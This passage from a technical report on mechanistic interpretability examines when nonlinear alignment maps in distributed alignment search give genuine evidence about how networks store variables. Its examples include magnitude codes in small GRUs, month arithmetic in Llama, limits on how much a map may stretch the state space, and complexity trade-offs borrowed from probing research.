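In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that small recurrent networks store sequences nonlinearly. They distinguish a weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks store some concepts linearly, from a strong one, that they store all concepts linearly. Their result is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis.

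They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden state. At each step the network computes a candidate state u and a gate z, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The new state is

h(new) = (1 − z) ⊙ h(old) + z ⊙ u

A neuron whose gate is near 0 keeps its old value, and one whose gate is near 1 takes the candidate value. The task was to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The hidden state at the end of the input has to hold the whole sequence, so the token at each position is a high-level variable.

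Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace. To test this, they used DAS to train a rotation and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. This worked for networks with 512 or more neurons but not for smaller ones. They next guessed that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. This worked down to 256 neurons and partly at 128. Neither guess explained how networks with 48 or 64 neurons solved the task.

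The gates suggested how the networks stored the tokens. In the largest network, the gates of different neurons closed sharply at different positions, so each group of neurons kept the token it had just received. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the same neurons as the earlier ones, but at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network has to remove the largest layer to reach the next.

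A single number can illustrate the idea. Let token a be 1 and token b be −1, and give each position 0.4 times the weight of the one before, the ratio that Csordás and colleagues used in a toy network of their own. The sequence (a, b, b) becomes

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44

This is positive, so the first token is a. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second token is b. Adding back 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also b. The method works because the later tokens together never outweigh the current one. A GRU can do the subtraction because each token it produces becomes its next input.

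The three variables in this example share one dimension, so no rotation can give each its own coordinate. Changing one of them is still easy. To replace the second token with a, we add 0.4 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.8. The total becomes 1.24, which decodes as (a, a, b).

Csordás and colleagues built their intervention on the same principle. To replace the token at position j, they changed the hidden state h to

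h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b

E holds one learned vector for each of the 30 tokens. The scale s(j) depends only on the position, and g, γ, β and b contain one learned number per neuron. The intervention counts as a success if the network then repeats the sequence with the new token in place, so guessing would almost never succeed. The results, in percent, are averages over five trained networks of each size:

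| Neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear, single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The single-token test is harder than the other two because it replaces about half of the tokens at once. The pair test and the magnitude test both change one token at a time. With 64 neurons, the pair test succeeded 1% of the time and the magnitude test succeeded 87% of the time.

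The linear search might have failed because DAS trains badly on small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence, so they could not remove stored tokens one by one. With 64 neurons, these networks solved the task, and the linear search for pairs reached 95%. DAS can therefore find linear storage in networks this small when it exists.

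The likely reason for the difference is that storing 30 tokens at nine positions linearly requires distinguishing 270 directions, which is hard with 64 neurons. Storing them by magnitude requires only 30 directions, each at several scales.

### Why this nonlinear map is informative

An IIA of 87% from a RevNet would be weak evidence that a GRU implements the algorithm, since RevNets also score highly on networks that do not implement it. The magnitude map is better evidence because its form limits how much of the network's computation it can perform itself. The vector it adds depends only on the old token, the new token and the position, so it cannot act like the lookup table in the proof of Theorem 1. Each token must also have the same vector at every position, up to scale.

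The map is also small, and a nonlinear map is not necessarily more flexible than a linear one. With 64 neurons, the map has 2,176 learned parameters, while a rotation of the same space has 2,016 degrees of freedom. With 1,024 neurons, the map has 34,816 parameters, while the rotation has 523,776 degrees of freedom.

The map also fails when the hypothesis is wrong. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential scaling, accuracy fell to 21%. The 64-neuron networks that could not peel off tokens had learned the same task, but the full map reached only 41% on them.

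However, the map's success alone does not establish magnitude coding. The map scored 94% on the largest networks, which have a separate linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that those networks also close their gates in order, so a mixture of scales across neurons can produce a similar pattern. The case for magnitude coding in the small networks therefore also depends on the failure of the linear maps and the behaviour of the gates.

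This also differs from an ordinary interchange intervention because the experimenters know which token they are replacing, so they look up its vector instead of reading it from the hidden state. A full alignment map would have to read the token from the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues constructed such a map from a probe, a small model trained to decode the hidden state, which identifies the token with the largest magnitude, subtracts it and repeats. For networks with 64 neurons, the probe recovered the whole sequence 97% of the time, so the map is approximately invertible. They showed that a swap in the map's coordinates adds the same difference of token vectors. But the source contributes only the identity of its token to this swap, whereas a linear swap copies numbers directly from the source's hidden state.

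General-purpose probes did much worse on these networks. A linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, and a nonlinear network that read all positions at once recovered only 4%, so extra flexibility helped little without the right procedure for reading the state. Later tokens also have very small weights (about 0.0007 for the ninth position in the example above), which matters for any rule that limits how far φ may stretch the space.

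The researchers arrived at the hypothesis after two others had failed and they had inspected the gates, rather than deriving it from a theory of memory that predated the experiments. They still fixed the form of the map before fitting it, and the gates provided evidence that didn't depend on any intervention score.

Magnitude coding suits a network that recalls a list in order or in reverse, but it cannot let the network access whichever item it needs at any time. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they argue that large language models might still need compact codes because these models handle an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. This is possible, but few of those features are relevant to any one text, and nearly perpendicular directions can share a space if only a few are active at a time. The GRU, by contrast, had to keep all nine tokens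 at once.

### How Llama adds months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. It found that, to work out which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The model does not use the method that circular features suggest, which is to start at August on a circle of 12 months and rotate half a turn.

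They used DAS with rotations and allowed each variable up to eight dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap the starting month, weekday or hour with an IIA above 95%. For example, copying the representation of the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" made the model answer December. Just after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points and swaps of the answer began to work almost perfectly, so the MLP had evidently combined the two inputs.

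If the model had rotated around the circle of months or weekdays, that circle should have appeared at the same place. Probes detected it at the token naming the month or weekday, but did not reliably detect it at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues then swapped states between different tasks. When they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from months to addition produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, and never produced a month. This result is stronger evidence than a high IIA within one task because they had trained the subspaces on each task separately, so they never trained a map to turn a month into a number.

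The model also stores the sum itself on circles, but different ones. It places a number n at an angle of 2πn/T on a circle with period T, for periods that include 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 shares its position with 4 and 24, and on the circle with period 2 it shares its position with every other even number. Together, these positions identify the number. This account has no separate step for carrying a one, which may help explain why the disputed carry digit is so hard to find in the same model.

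Each of these circles lies in a plane that linear probes can find. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues also steered the answers by moving states around the circles, but they had to scale up the movement tenfold, so these features may not fully control the answer.

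Linear blocks of 8 to 16 dimensions isolated every variable in the calculation. Neurons in the network multiplied and combined the inputs, but these nonlinear steps did not require a nonlinear φ. The study also shows that choosing a map from a visible shape is risky. The months do form a circle, but a map designed to rotate states around it at layer 18 would have been based on the wrong hypothesis.

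The study covers one model and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model converts 14 to February, so a variable in that later step could still be stored nonlinearly.

### Nonlinear maps on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. In one of its two tracks, on causal variables, a team submits a map and its inverse, names the coordinates that hold the variable, and is scored by IIA on test inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which one team entered this track with two nonlinear extensions of DAS.

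The simpler extension passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network before the tanh. The best IIA in any layer of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, was:

| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 79 | 79 |
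| Position of the right answer | 91 | – | 94 |
| The right answer itself | 100 | – | 100 |
| Carried one in addition | 65 | 65 | – |

The last two columns have gaps where the team submitted nothing. The gains are clear for city attributes, at 8 to 12 points averaged over layers. That task tests whether a method can isolate one attribute from the others. The gains are small for the multiple-choice questions, and there are none for the carried 1.

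The more flexible extension did no better than plain tanh, so the results do not show a benefit from the added capacity. The gain could still mean that Llama stores the attributes of cities nonlinearly and rotations capture only part of them. But Arad and colleagues state that the small network operates only during training. If they scored the map without it, the gain may instead come from a training procedure that finds a better linear map.

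They do not report a comparison with untrained models, and call for more controls to show that the variable is in the model and not in the map. The city results are a reason to run those controls but do not yet establish nonlinear storage.

The evidence for nonlinear storage in large language models is therefore weak. The magnitude code is well supported, but only in GRUs with at most a few hundred neurons. The circles in Llama fit inside linear subspaces, and the benchmark gains can plausibly be explained without nonlinear storage. The largest model these studies used was Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a frontier model. However, most searches have used linear maps, so the shortage of nonlinear examples is only weak evidence that they are rare.

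### Letting theory choose the map

The GRU study suggests a compromise between allowing only linear maps and allowing any invertible map. Researchers could permit a nonlinear φ if a hypothesis specifies its form before they fit it. The difficulty is coming up with such hypotheses.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) suggests adapting candidate algorithms from work in linguistics and cognitive science. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose also using linguistic theory to constrain the alignment map. They would restrict maps to subspaces consistent with known linguistic rules, test whether the features found are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and measure how localised those features are.

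One of their examples is nasal assimilation in Turkish, in which an n takes on the place of articulation of the next consonant. The form "sen" plus "ge" becomes "seŋge", where ŋ is the sound at the end of "sing", while "sen" plus "de" keeps its n. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off should produce "senge", and switching it on where the rule does not apply should produce "seŋde". They predict these outputs but report no experimental results.

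An unrestricted φ could satisfy these predictions in a network that has never represented the rule, so the theory would also have to restrict how φ reads and writes hidden states. The rule about n specifies which sounds should change, but not whether a network stores the rule as a direction, a circle or a magnitude. The proposal's reference to subspaces suggests that its maps would remain linear. If so, linguistics would narrow the choice among linear maps but wouldn't help find nonlinear variables.

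The nonlinear form of an intervention can come from a chosen geometry. *Roots for Verbs*, the abstract of a talk at Heidelberg University, describes a version of DAS that moves hidden states part of the way along shortest paths in hyperbolic space, a curved space often used for tree-like structures such as syntax. It reports that interventions on verbs had strong effects in tests of grammar, but that verbs had no special position in the hyperbolic geometry, measured by distance or norm. The interventions may have found something the model uses, but their success does little to support the geometry that motivated them.

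Csordás and colleagues had a more specific reason for their map. The gates of a GRU set how strongly each token enters the hidden state, so the map's scale corresponds to a mechanism they could observe. Transformers have no such gates, but researchers can look for similar evidence in their weights and activations. Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons that compute a sum with a given period write to the plane that represents that period. If there were similar evidence for a proposed nonlinear map in the components that write and read the variable, a high IIA would be easier to credit to the network.

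## Limiting how much the map may stretch or bend the state space

Researchers who have no hypothesis about the form of a nonlinear map can still limit how much it distorts the space of hidden states. The lookup table in the proof of Theorem 1 may send neighbouring codes to states far apart, and forbidding such jumps would exclude the table without requiring φ to be linear. Requiring φ to be invertible does not help, because the map in the proof is already invertible. Stricter requirements range from smoothness, which excludes very little, to a ban on all stretching, which leaves only rotations.

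### Smooth maps can match any finite list of states

A smooth map has no jumps or corners. On a line, this is restrictive because a continuous invertible function must either preserve the order of points or reverse it. In two or more dimensions, points can move around one another. A smooth invertible map can push one state along a thin tube that avoids all the others and leave everything outside the tube in place. Repeating this for each state carries any finite list of distinct states to any other such list of the same length. An experiment uses a finite list of swaps, so a smooth φ can score as high as the lookup table.

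No experiment tests infinitely many inputs, but smoothness could matter if one did. When infinitely many hidden states lie in a bounded region, some of them cluster around a point, and a continuous φ must place their codes close together too.

The RevNets that Sutter and colleagues used as alignment maps have the same freedom. Two layers are enough to send every state on the list to its target if no two states share a second half and no two targets do. The first layer's F changes the first half based on the second, so it can give every state a different first half. Its G can then use these first halves to move every second half to its target, and the second layer's F can use the new second halves to move every first half to its target. A third layer can handle states or targets that share a half. F and G only have to take the right values at finitely many points, although longer lists need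 larger F and G.

Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators*, proved more generally that affine coupling layers, combined with invertible linear maps, can approximate any invertible map in two or more dimensions, provided the map and its inverse are twice differentiable. An affine coupling layer leaves some coordinates unchanged, multiplies the others by one learned function of the unchanged coordinates, and adds another. Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues (2022), in *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks*, applied the same framework to neural ordinary differential equations, which move each state along a learned flow.

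For affine layers, the theorem guarantees only a small average error over a region. A finite list of states has no volume, so the error could still be large at exactly the states tested in an experiment. For two more flexible designs, deep sigmoidal flows and sum-of-squares polynomial flows, Teshima and colleagues proved that the largest error in the region can be made as small as required. This is enough for a false match because each answer comes from a whole ball of states. RevNet layers add but never multiply, so the theorem does not directly cover them, but the layer-by-layer argument above does.

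### A smooth false match for the XOR network

A smooth map can produce a false match, as in the two-neuron XOR network, where nothing downstream uses the second neuron's copy of a. A simple smooth map can match this network perfectly to the algorithm v XOR b, with v = a, but no linear map can.

The map first swaps the two coordinates. It then twists the plane around the point (1, 0), rotating everything within a distance of 1 by half a turn. The rotation angle falls gradually to zero at a distance of √5, and the twist doesn't move points further out.

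| Input (a, b) | Hidden state | After the exchange | After the twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

In the last column, the first coordinate is the sign of a and the second is the sign of b. Swapping the first coordinate therefore gives the code of the input with a from the source and b from the base. The inverse map φ⁻¹ returns the natural state for that input, and the network outputs the correct answer. IIA is 16/16, although φ⁻¹ is what combines a with b.

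This map is continuous, so requiring continuity doesn't exclude it. Excluding it requires a limit on how much φ may stretch the space.

### How to measure stretching

Let ‖x − y‖ be the distance between two states. The Lipschitz constant of φ is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of states. If φ takes two states at distance d and places their codes at distance D, then L must be at least D/d. In the XOR example, φ takes the states (1, −1) and (1, 1), which are 2 apart, and places them 2.83 apart, so L must be at least 1.41. The closest states in the third layer of the equality network were about 0.0003 apart. Placing their codes at a distance of 1 would require an L of more than 3,000.

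A limit on L alone excludes nothing. Dividing every code by 1,000 makes L a thousand times smaller, and φ⁻¹ then multiplies by 1,000, so every swap produces the same state as before. The limit must therefore also cover shrinking. *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses a two-sided condition of this kind:

μ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ν‖x − y‖

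A map that meets the condition with μ greater than zero is called (μ, ν)-bi-Lipschitz. Rescaling the codes multiplies μ and ν by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For the tightest possible μ and ν, the ratio K = ν/μ is the map's condition number. A local version compares the largest and smallest stretch across all directions at a single point.

K is at least 1. At K = 1, φ can only rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly rescale the space. Shifting and rescaling don't affect swaps, so this case is the original form of DAS. Raising the limit on K therefore relaxes the constraint gradually, from rotations to unrestricted maps.

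Researchers could enforce such a limit in a RevNet. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the stretching of additive coupling layers. If the function a layer adds has a Lipschitz constant at most c, neither the layer nor its inverse can stretch any distance by more than a factor of 1 + c. A ten-layer RevNet has 20 such steps, so its K is at most (1 + c)⁴⁰, which is about 45 for c = 0.1 and about a trillion for c = 1. Affine coupling layers are harder to control because the paper bounds their stretching only within a limited region.

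### What a limit on stretching excludes

The next few bounds follow directly from these definitions and are not published results. The first concerns how far a swap can move a state. If the base and source states are d apart, φ places their codes at most νd apart. Replacing some of the base's coordinates with the source's moves the base's code by no more than that, and φ⁻¹ turns this into a movement of at most νd/μ. Therefore

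‖h′ − h(b)‖ ≤ K‖h(s) − h(b)‖

Let r be the distance from the base's state to the nearest state that gives a different answer. If the swap has to change the answer, K must be at least r/d.

This bound has no effect on the XOR network, where natural states are at least 2 apart and a different answer is only 1 away, so K only has to be at least 1/2. It matters in the third layer of the equality network, where some states are very close together. Suppose r is 0.05, roughly half the smallest distance measured there between states that require different outputs. States that differ in an equality can be as little as 0.015 apart, so swapping an equality requires K to be at least about 3. States that differ only in which objects they represent can be 0.0003 apart. If both have a matching first pair, importing the first object from one into the other must change the answer, so K must be at least about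 170. Limiting K to 50 would therefore exclude "identity of first argument" in that layer, but this bound would not exclude the equalities.

Variables with many values are also costly if φ gives them few coordinates. Let the variable have n values and k coordinates, and let R be the largest distance between natural states. Suppose that any two values lead to different answers on some base, and that the resulting states must be at least Δ apart for the answers to be confident. Since n codes must fit into a limited space without crowding,

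K ≥ (Δ/R)(n^(1/k) − 1)

If the variable has 10,000 values and Δ is a tenth of R, K must be at least about 1,000 with one coordinate and about 10 with two. With four or more coordinates, the formula gives a value below 1, so it excludes no maps. In the Pythia experiments, the variable had two values and was assigned half of the layer's coordinates, so this bound would not have restricted those maps.

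A fairly strict limit on stretching also allows the smooth false match for XOR. The map stretches the plane only where the twist angle changes. The stretching is most even if the angle falls in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, which gives K ≈ 17. No linear map can produce this match, whatever its condition number, so linearity and limited stretching exclude different maps.

Parasite features need even less stretching. The linear map φ(d, z) = (d, z − d), which falsely matched a small adding network to a carry variable, has a condition number of about 2.6. Some false matches need only a rotation, which has K = 1, so no limit on K can exclude them all.

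### A genuine code that needs stretching

A tight limit can also reject a variable that the network really stores. In the simplified magnitude code from the recurrent networks, token a is 1, token b is −1, and each position has 0.4 times the weight of the one before. Suppose a layer with at least nine neurons stores nine tokens this way along one direction. An alignment map should give each token its own coordinate.

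For every token's coordinate to be 1 or −1, φ must magnify the ninth token by a factor of 1/0.4⁸, or about 1,500, while leaving the first at its original size, so K must be at least 1,500. A researcher can avoid most of this magnification by using smaller numbers for the later coordinates, since rescaling a block does not change the result of any swap.

Some of the distortion remains whatever scales the researcher chooses. With three tokens, the sequences (a, a, a) and (b, b, b) have the values 1.56 and −1.56, which are 3.12 apart. The values of (a, b, b) and (b, a, a) are 0.44 and −0.44, which are only 0.88 apart. All three tokens differ in both pairs, so φ must place the two sequences in each pair the same distance apart in code. K must therefore be at least 3.12/0.88, or about 3.5. With nine tokens, the same argument gives a minimum of about 5.

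So any limit on K that allows this genuine code also allows the false carry variable, which needs a K of only 2.6. A limit of 4 rules out the genuine code but allows the false variable. The two examples come from different networks, so a researcher could set a separate limit for each, but would need some knowledge of how each network stores its variables.

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that varies how much an alignment map may stretch the state space. Sutter and colleagues varied the depth and width of their RevNets, which affects stretching only indirectly. How IIA changes with K in real networks is therefore unknown.

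### The same problem in independent component analysis

Statisticians faced a similar choice of map class in independent component analysis (ICA). The task is to recover independent sources, such as the voices of people in a room, using only recorded data in which an unknown function has mixed them. A problem is identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the sources.

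If the mixing function is linear, ICA is identifiable as long as at most one source has a Gaussian distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is not identifiable for general nonlinear functions. One of their constructions, described in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022), rotates points around a centre by an angle that depends on their distance from it. If the sources are uniformly distributed, this rotation mixes them but leaves their distribution unchanged, so we cannot tell the true sources from the mixed ones using the data. The twist in the XOR example is a rotation of the same kind.

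Buchholz and colleagues asked which restrictions on the mixing function make the sources recoverable:

| Mixing function | Are the sources identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Linear | Yes, with at most one Gaussian source |
| Conformal, which preserves all angles | Yes, under mild conditions on the sources |
| Orthogonal, which keeps the coordinate directions at right angles | Locally, but the general case is open |
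| Volume-preserving | No |
| Any smooth invertible function | No |

"Locally" means that if the function is known near the edge of the data region, any gradual change to the solution inside the region either takes it out of the class or changes the distribution. False solutions that can't be reached by such gradual changes could still exist, and Buchholz and colleagues give examples that use polar coordinates and work when the data look the same from every direction.

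Conformal and volume-preserving maps differ in rigidity, the extent to which a rule about small regions restricts the whole map. Buchholz and colleagues compare rigid maps to solids, which can only turn and shift, and volume-preserving maps to incompressible fluids, which can also be stirred. With n neurons, preserving volume imposes one equation on the map's derivative at each point, whereas preserving angles imposes n(n + 1)/2 − 1, or 135 when n is 16. They also prove that in more than two dimensions, a volume-preserving map can carry any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length.

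This result is relevant to the experiments on nonlinear alignment maps because every RevNet layer only shears the space, without changing its volume. The RevNets therefore already met a restriction that sounds substantial, yet they still matched algorithms to untrained networks.

Requiring φ to be conformal, meaning that it preserves angles, is too restrictive because it leads back to rotations. By a theorem of Liouville, a conformal map in more than two dimensions can only rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly rescale the space, unless it involves an inversion, which turns the space inside out around a point. An inversion is undefined at that point, so such a map cannot serve as an alignment map for the whole space.

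Maps that almost preserve distances are nearly as restricted. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, use a result from the theory of elastic materials. If a map's derivative is close to some rotation at every point of a connected region, the whole map is close to a single rotation with a shift. The rotation cannot drift from place to place without stretching the space. A very tight limit on K therefore allows little more than DAS does. Their bound contains a constant that depends on the dimension and the region, so it does not determine how tight the limit must be for a given layer.

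The condition must hold throughout the region, including between the natural states. If we slightly narrow the band in which the XOR map's twist changes, the map only rotates or reflects the plane near each of the four natural states. If training measured stretching only at those states, the penalty would be zero, but the map would still produce a perfect false match.

Buchholz and Schölkopf also warn about restrictions that make a problem identifiable in theory but allow functions arbitrarily close to false solutions. For example, piecewise linear mixing functions are identifiable up to a linear map when the sources are Gaussian, but they can approximate any continuous function, including the distance-dependent rotation. They mixed two Gaussian sources with such an approximation and trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, to recover them.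 Although the network started at the true solution, training moved it to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The signal in the data was evidently too weak to overcome the method's bias toward simple maps. Similarly, a trained φ may stretch or bend the state space much less than its map class allows, but that limit comes from the training method, and a different method might find a different map.

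The comparison with ICA has limits. ICA assumes the sources are statistically independent, whereas an algorithm's variables may be closely related. Interchange interventions also provide information that ICA lacks. But they don't solve the problem when φ is unrestricted, because φ determines what each intervention does to the hidden state.

### Changes of coordinates that preserve an abstraction

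Some nonlinear changes to φ are harmless however much they stretch the space. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies them for a representation already divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. A change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it consists of an invertible transformation within each block, possibly followed by a reordering of the coordinates that keeps track of which block each one belongs to.

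They illustrate this with two binary coordinates, x1 and x2, each of which holds one variable. The transformation

(y1, y2) = (x1 XOR x2, x2)

is invertible but mixes the blocks. Setting x1 to 0 in the old coordinates means copying y2 into y1 in the new ones. This is no longer an intervention that sets a coordinate to a fixed value, and reading the first variable now requires both coordinates. A transformation that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction if the added terms cancel out, but this is not guaranteed.

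This result shows that K is an imperfect measure of how suspicious an alignment map is. Multiplying one block by 1,000 can make K about a thousand times larger without changing any swap. Bending a block in a complicated way can also raise K, and it changes no swap if it uses no other block. A fair limit would therefore apply to the smallest K a map can reach after such changes, as in the calculation for the magnitude code. The false matches for XOR and the carry depend on how φ combines information across blocks, which these changes cannot undo.

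Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether interventions transfer between separately trained models. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on synthetic data with two pairs of hidden factors, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They changed one factor by editing a block in the reference model, and used fitted maps between corresponding blocks to make the same edit in the other four. The squared error, relative to the variation in the data, was at most 0.012 in all four models, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The test conditions were favourable because the models had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data, and the researchers used the factors' true values to identify the blocks.

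The theorem from Zaghw and colleagues assumes the blocks and the abstraction. It shows that the internal coordinates of a correct block don't matter, but it cannot show that a block is correct. Each φ that Theorem 1 allows defines its own blocks, and their theorem would apply to the false blocks as well as the true ones.

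## Weighing accuracy against the complexity of the map

Requiring φ to be linear or limiting how much it can stretch still admits some false matches, and either restriction can exclude variables that a network stores. Sutter and colleagues suggest that researchers who have no reason to expect linear storage study how IIA changes with the complexity of φ. An experimenter would fit maps of increasing complexity and report the IIA of each instead of a single score. A simple φ should be enough for a high IIA if the network computes most of the algorithm, but φ should need to be more complex if it has to compute the algorithm itself. The idea comes from an older debate about probes.

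### The same trade-off in probing

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states of a frozen network. Probing involves no interventions, so it cannot show that the network uses the variable. But choosing a probe raises the same difficulty as choosing φ, because a simple probe may miss the variable and a complex one may learn to compute it itself.

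Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that looking only at accuracy or only at simplicity gives useless answers. Earlier work had shown that, under a weak assumption, a language model's hidden states contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The accuracy of an unlimited probe therefore depends on the sentence and not on the model, much as injectivity makes every variable available to an unrestricted φ. With the simplest linear probes, the best representation encoded only the identity of each word. It beat BERT because a word's identity almost determines its part of speech. In English, giving each word its most common tag is correct 86% of the time.

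Pimentel and colleagues therefore treat accuracy and complexity as two separate objectives. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the family is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes together form the Pareto frontier. The Pareto hypervolume summarises the frontier as the area under it, up to a fixed maximum complexity, because without a maximum the area would be infinite. They advise against reporting the hypervolume without the frontier.

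For a linear probe with weight matrix W, they measured complexity by the rank of W or by its nuclear norm, written ‖W‖*, which is the sum of its singular values. Training with the norm minimises

− Σ log p(label | h) + λ‖W‖*

A larger λ gives a simpler and usually less accurate probe, so training with different values of λ traces out the curve. For nonlinear probes, they measured how easily a probe memorises by training the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels and recording its accuracy on those training labels.

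Harder tasks produced more informative curves. When the probe was trained to recover the grammatical structure of whole English sentences, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, whose word vectors do not depend on the rest of the sentence.

### Measuring the map in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's accuracy and complexity into one quantity, the description length. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know the labels. If Bob already had the trained probe, each label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Because he doesn't have it, the total must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

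The variational code includes this cost explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p(label | h) ]

Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over the probe's weights before seeing the labels. Training produces a second distribution, β, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, in bits. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions adds few bits, because Alice does not need to send it precisely.

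The online code includes the cost indirectly. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ N − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, N is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code.

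Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an older language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags. On its word embeddings, a probe predicted the real tags with 93.7% accuracy, but it reached 96.3% on a control task that gave each word an arbitrary tag. The variational code, however, was 163 kilobits long for the real tags and 267 for the arbitrary ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight, while description length was always shorter for the real tags.

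Description length also separated trained from random weights. At ELMo's first layer above the embeddings, the probe had 97.8% accuracy and a 192-kilobit online code with trained weights, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits with random ones. The difference is visible in accuracy too, since the error rate almost doubles with random weights, but the code length also reflects how much data the probe needed.

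This report extends the same calculation to alignment maps, which Voita and Titov did not do. With logarithms in base 2, the DAS loss is the number of bits needed to send the algorithm's outputs to someone who has the network, the inputs and φ. Adding the number of bits needed to send φ gives the full description length.

Weighing accuracy against the complexity of the map would show how little the lookup table from the proof of Theorem 1 saves. The three-shape task has 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, so sending a true-or-false output for each pair takes 6,561 bits. Listing the table entry by entry takes at least one bit for each of the 6,480 pairs in which base and source differ, so the table saves at most 81 bits.

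However, an algorithm that fits on a page also has a short description, so a φ that runs the algorithm itself could have one too, provided it can easily read the necessary facts about the input from the hidden state. Description length therefore penalises a map for memorising answers much more reliably than for computing them.

### How IIA changes with map size and training

Sutter and colleagues ran several sweeps over map size. In the first layer of the trained equality network, they used one-layer RevNets and varied the hidden size and the number of coordinates swapped for each variable. For "both equality relations", mean IIA over five runs rose as either increased. The results were similar for "left equality relation" and in the other layers.

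The number of swapped coordinates is therefore a second kind of complexity, and a curve drawn for one intervention size may look different for another. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that one coordinate per variable is enough in theory, but a small RevNet evidently learns to carry a variable in eight coordinates more easily than in one.

They also followed the equality network through training, with eight coordinates per variable. The most complex map already scored well on the untrained network, while simpler maps improved gradually as the network learned.

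The sweep on Pythia-410M used the indirect object task and RevNets with a hidden size of 64. The model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. Eight-layer maps had nearly perfect accuracy at every step, including before training. Four-layer maps did similarly well except for a dip at step 1,000. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy later in training. The accuracy of orthogonal maps followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only at the end.

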